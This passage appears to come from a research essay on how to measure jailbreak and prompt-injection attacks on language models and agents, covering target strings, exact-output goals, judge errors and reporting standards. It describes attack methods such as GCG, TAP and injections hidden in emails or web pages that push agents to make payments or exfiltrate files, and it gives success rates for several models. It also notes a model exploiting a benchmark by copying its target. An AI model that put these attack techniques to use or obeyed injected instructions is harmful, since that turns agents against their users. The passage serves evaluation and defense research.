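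Because the input is longer than the target, a solution should always exist, such as an instruction to repeat the string. Only GPT-5.5 exploited this. Within eight attempts, it wrote an algorithm that started with the target already in the input and reached a loss of 0.04 on new strings. The researchers excluded this algorithm from the main comparison because it was no better at searching. Li and colleagues' investigator had learned much the same trick, writing "repeat after me".

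Requiring the input to be shorter than the target would prevent copying, but almost no random string has a shorter input that produces it. Banning the target's tokens from the input, as Jones and colleagues did in their audits, would also prevent copying, but the benchmark could then no longer guarantee that a solution exists.

### When the exact output is the goal

One way to tell whether a target string is the goal or a proxy is to ask whether a reworded output would also count as success. It would for a harmful request, so the string is a proxy, but not for a memorization test like the one by Schwarzschild and colleagues, where the string is the goal. A trojan's known payload can also be the goal.

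Many attacks on AI agents have exact goals too. In prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page, to make it act against its user's wishes. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* describes a contest in which more than 400 people made over 250,000 attempts to do this. They succeeded at least once against each of 13 frontier models. (CAISI is the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation.)

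Some attacks work only if the agent reproduces a string exactly, such as the account number for a payment or a malicious link. Software can check for these strings without a judge. In *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026), an attack succeeds if the attacker's string appears in the arguments of an action the agent takes, but not if the agent only quotes it in a warning to the user.

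The exact output may still be a poor target for the search. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, ran GCG in AgentDojo, a simulated workplace where software checks what the agent did. They targeted a sentence in which the agent agrees to the attacker's request, rather than the exact command that calls a tool, because such commands use many tokens and small errors break them. In a small comparison, the sentence worked better than the command.

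That sentence is a proxy, like "Sure, here is", but it can't inflate the success rate, because an agent that agrees and then does nothing fails AgentDojo's check. It can still make the search less effective. On Qwen3-4B, GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time and TAP 45.2%. TAP uses one language model to rewrite the injected text and another to score the agent's response. Hofer and colleagues attribute the gap to GCG's unstable optimization at practical budgets, not to its target. Exact targets can also work well with better timing, as OPUR's results with tool names show.

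Exact checks can also be too strict. *AgentArmor* (2025) objects that if an attacker asks for all of a user's unread emails, AgentDojo counts the attack as a failure when the agent leaves out one email or misspells the address. This rule makes sense for an attack that needs every detail to be right, but it overstates how well a defense works, because an agent that tries to send a user's emails to a stranger has clearly followed the attacker's instructions.

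*Render Before Reading* (Zhang, Baroian and colleagues, 2026) uses both kinds of rule. On the paper's own benchmark, any working call to the target tool counts as a success, whatever its arguments. With no defense in place, the attacks on Grok 4.3 succeeded on 100% of tasks there and 32.3% on AgentDojo, which uses a strict rule. The tasks also differ, so the rule explains at most part of the gap. The paper also reports AgentDojo results under a looser rule, which helps readers separate failed attacks from near misses.

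A fixed goal for the output doesn't justify testing only fixed inputs. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tested seven web-browsing agents on 1,024 tasks, first with prewritten injections and then with up to 64 attempts that adapted to each agent. Some attacks needed only to change the agent's answer, while others had to make it change something in an application. The table gives success rates for three of the agents.

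| Agent | Prewritten injection | Adapted, all goals | Adapted, answer only | Adapted, change in an application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 2.1% | 30.7% | 40.6% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.5% | 65.2% | 81.4% | 28.5% |
| Haiku 4.5 | 0.6% | 78.8% | 86.0% | 59.5% |

All three agents look almost equally safe against the prewritten injections, but the choice of goal makes a large difference after the injections are adapted. Sonnet 5 seems fairly robust if the test covers only changes in applications, but much less robust if it covers answers.

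### What a test should report

When a string stands in for a behavior, readers need to know what the string was, who chose it, how many others the researchers tried, and whether they fitted it to the tested model, as AdvPrefix does, or took it from a benchmark. A report should give the exact tokens as well as the text, because models are sensitive to the placement of spaces and other invisible characters. In one of Beyer and colleagues' experiments on Llama-2, mishandling a single whitespace token reduced GCG's success rate by 28%.

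It also matters whether a defense's developers used the string in training. R2D2, a defense trained against GCG, holds up fairly well against other attacks that use the benchmark's target strings, but Beyer and colleagues point out that it remains vulnerable to PAIR, in which a language model rewrites the prompt without relying much on a target. A report on such a defense should include at least one string or attack that was not used in its training.

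The final loss and the share of answers that contain the target string help readers tell a weak search from a poor objective. Researchers should also report the compute budget, decoding method and system prompt. When Beyer and colleagues ran GCG on Llama-3.1 8B, the success rate ranged from 71% to 85% across several reasonable setups with a system prompt, and was 47% without one.

Measuring success requires a judge that neither chose the string nor guided the search. Even an independent judge can distort a comparison. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems both give harmful answers half the time, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's answers correctly, yet the measured success rates are 60% and 46%. This can happen if the judge catches 90% of the first system's harmful answers and wrongly flags 30% of its harmless ones, but catches only 76% of the second system's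 harmful answers and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones.

Beyer and colleagues compared two popular judges on more than five million responses and found their verdicts diverged by up to 25% for particular attacks and 24% for particular models. They recommend using several judges and having a person check about 100 responses for each new attack or defense. Choosing easier cases helps only a little. When *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested only the 41 behaviors that judges handled best, their average accuracy was still only 70%.

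Researchers should report results for each string separately, along with the share of requests on which at least one worked. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* makes a similar case for reporting each goal of a prompt injection separately. In tests on a 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the average success rate across five goals was 57%, but the rate varied widely by goal, and the potential consequences ranged from a harmless email to the theft of a user's files. With 25 attempts at each attack, the average rose to 80%.

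A method can look better because it gets more attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported 31% success for GCG and 89% for a method that varied the decoding settings. GCG was scored on one answer per request, while the other method was scored on the best of 392. If each answer independently has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 will be harmful about 98% of the time.

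A useful control for a jailbreak test is to sample answers to the original request, without any optimized text, as many times as the attack is sampled. Chouldechova and colleagues did this with 160 requests to Llama-2 7B, sampling 50 answers per request at a high temperature (which makes sampling more random). For 83% of the requests, at least one answer was judged harmful. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same requests scored 88%, though with a different judge. Many of the requests were also fairly innocent, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps, so a high score on them is weak evidence of danger. As a control, a prompt injection test can also give the agent the attacker's task as an ordinary user request, as AgentDojo does, to check whether the agent can do it at all.

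Reports should also show how uncertain the success rate is. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 requests, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 42% to 58%, before allowing for any errors by the judge.

An invented example shows how these figures work together. Suppose that a tester runs GCG with two strings and judges one answer per request.

| | Standard "Sure, here is" | Opening fitted to the model | No optimized text |
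|---|---|---|---|
| Median final loss | 0.3 | 0.6 | – |
| Model writes the target string | 90% | 75% | – |
| Success, independent judge | 10% | 45% | 8% |

The model wrote the standard string nine times out of ten, yet the string led to harmful answers only slightly more often than the plain request did, so optimizing further toward it would probably not help much. The fitted opening appeared less often but led to many more harmful answers.
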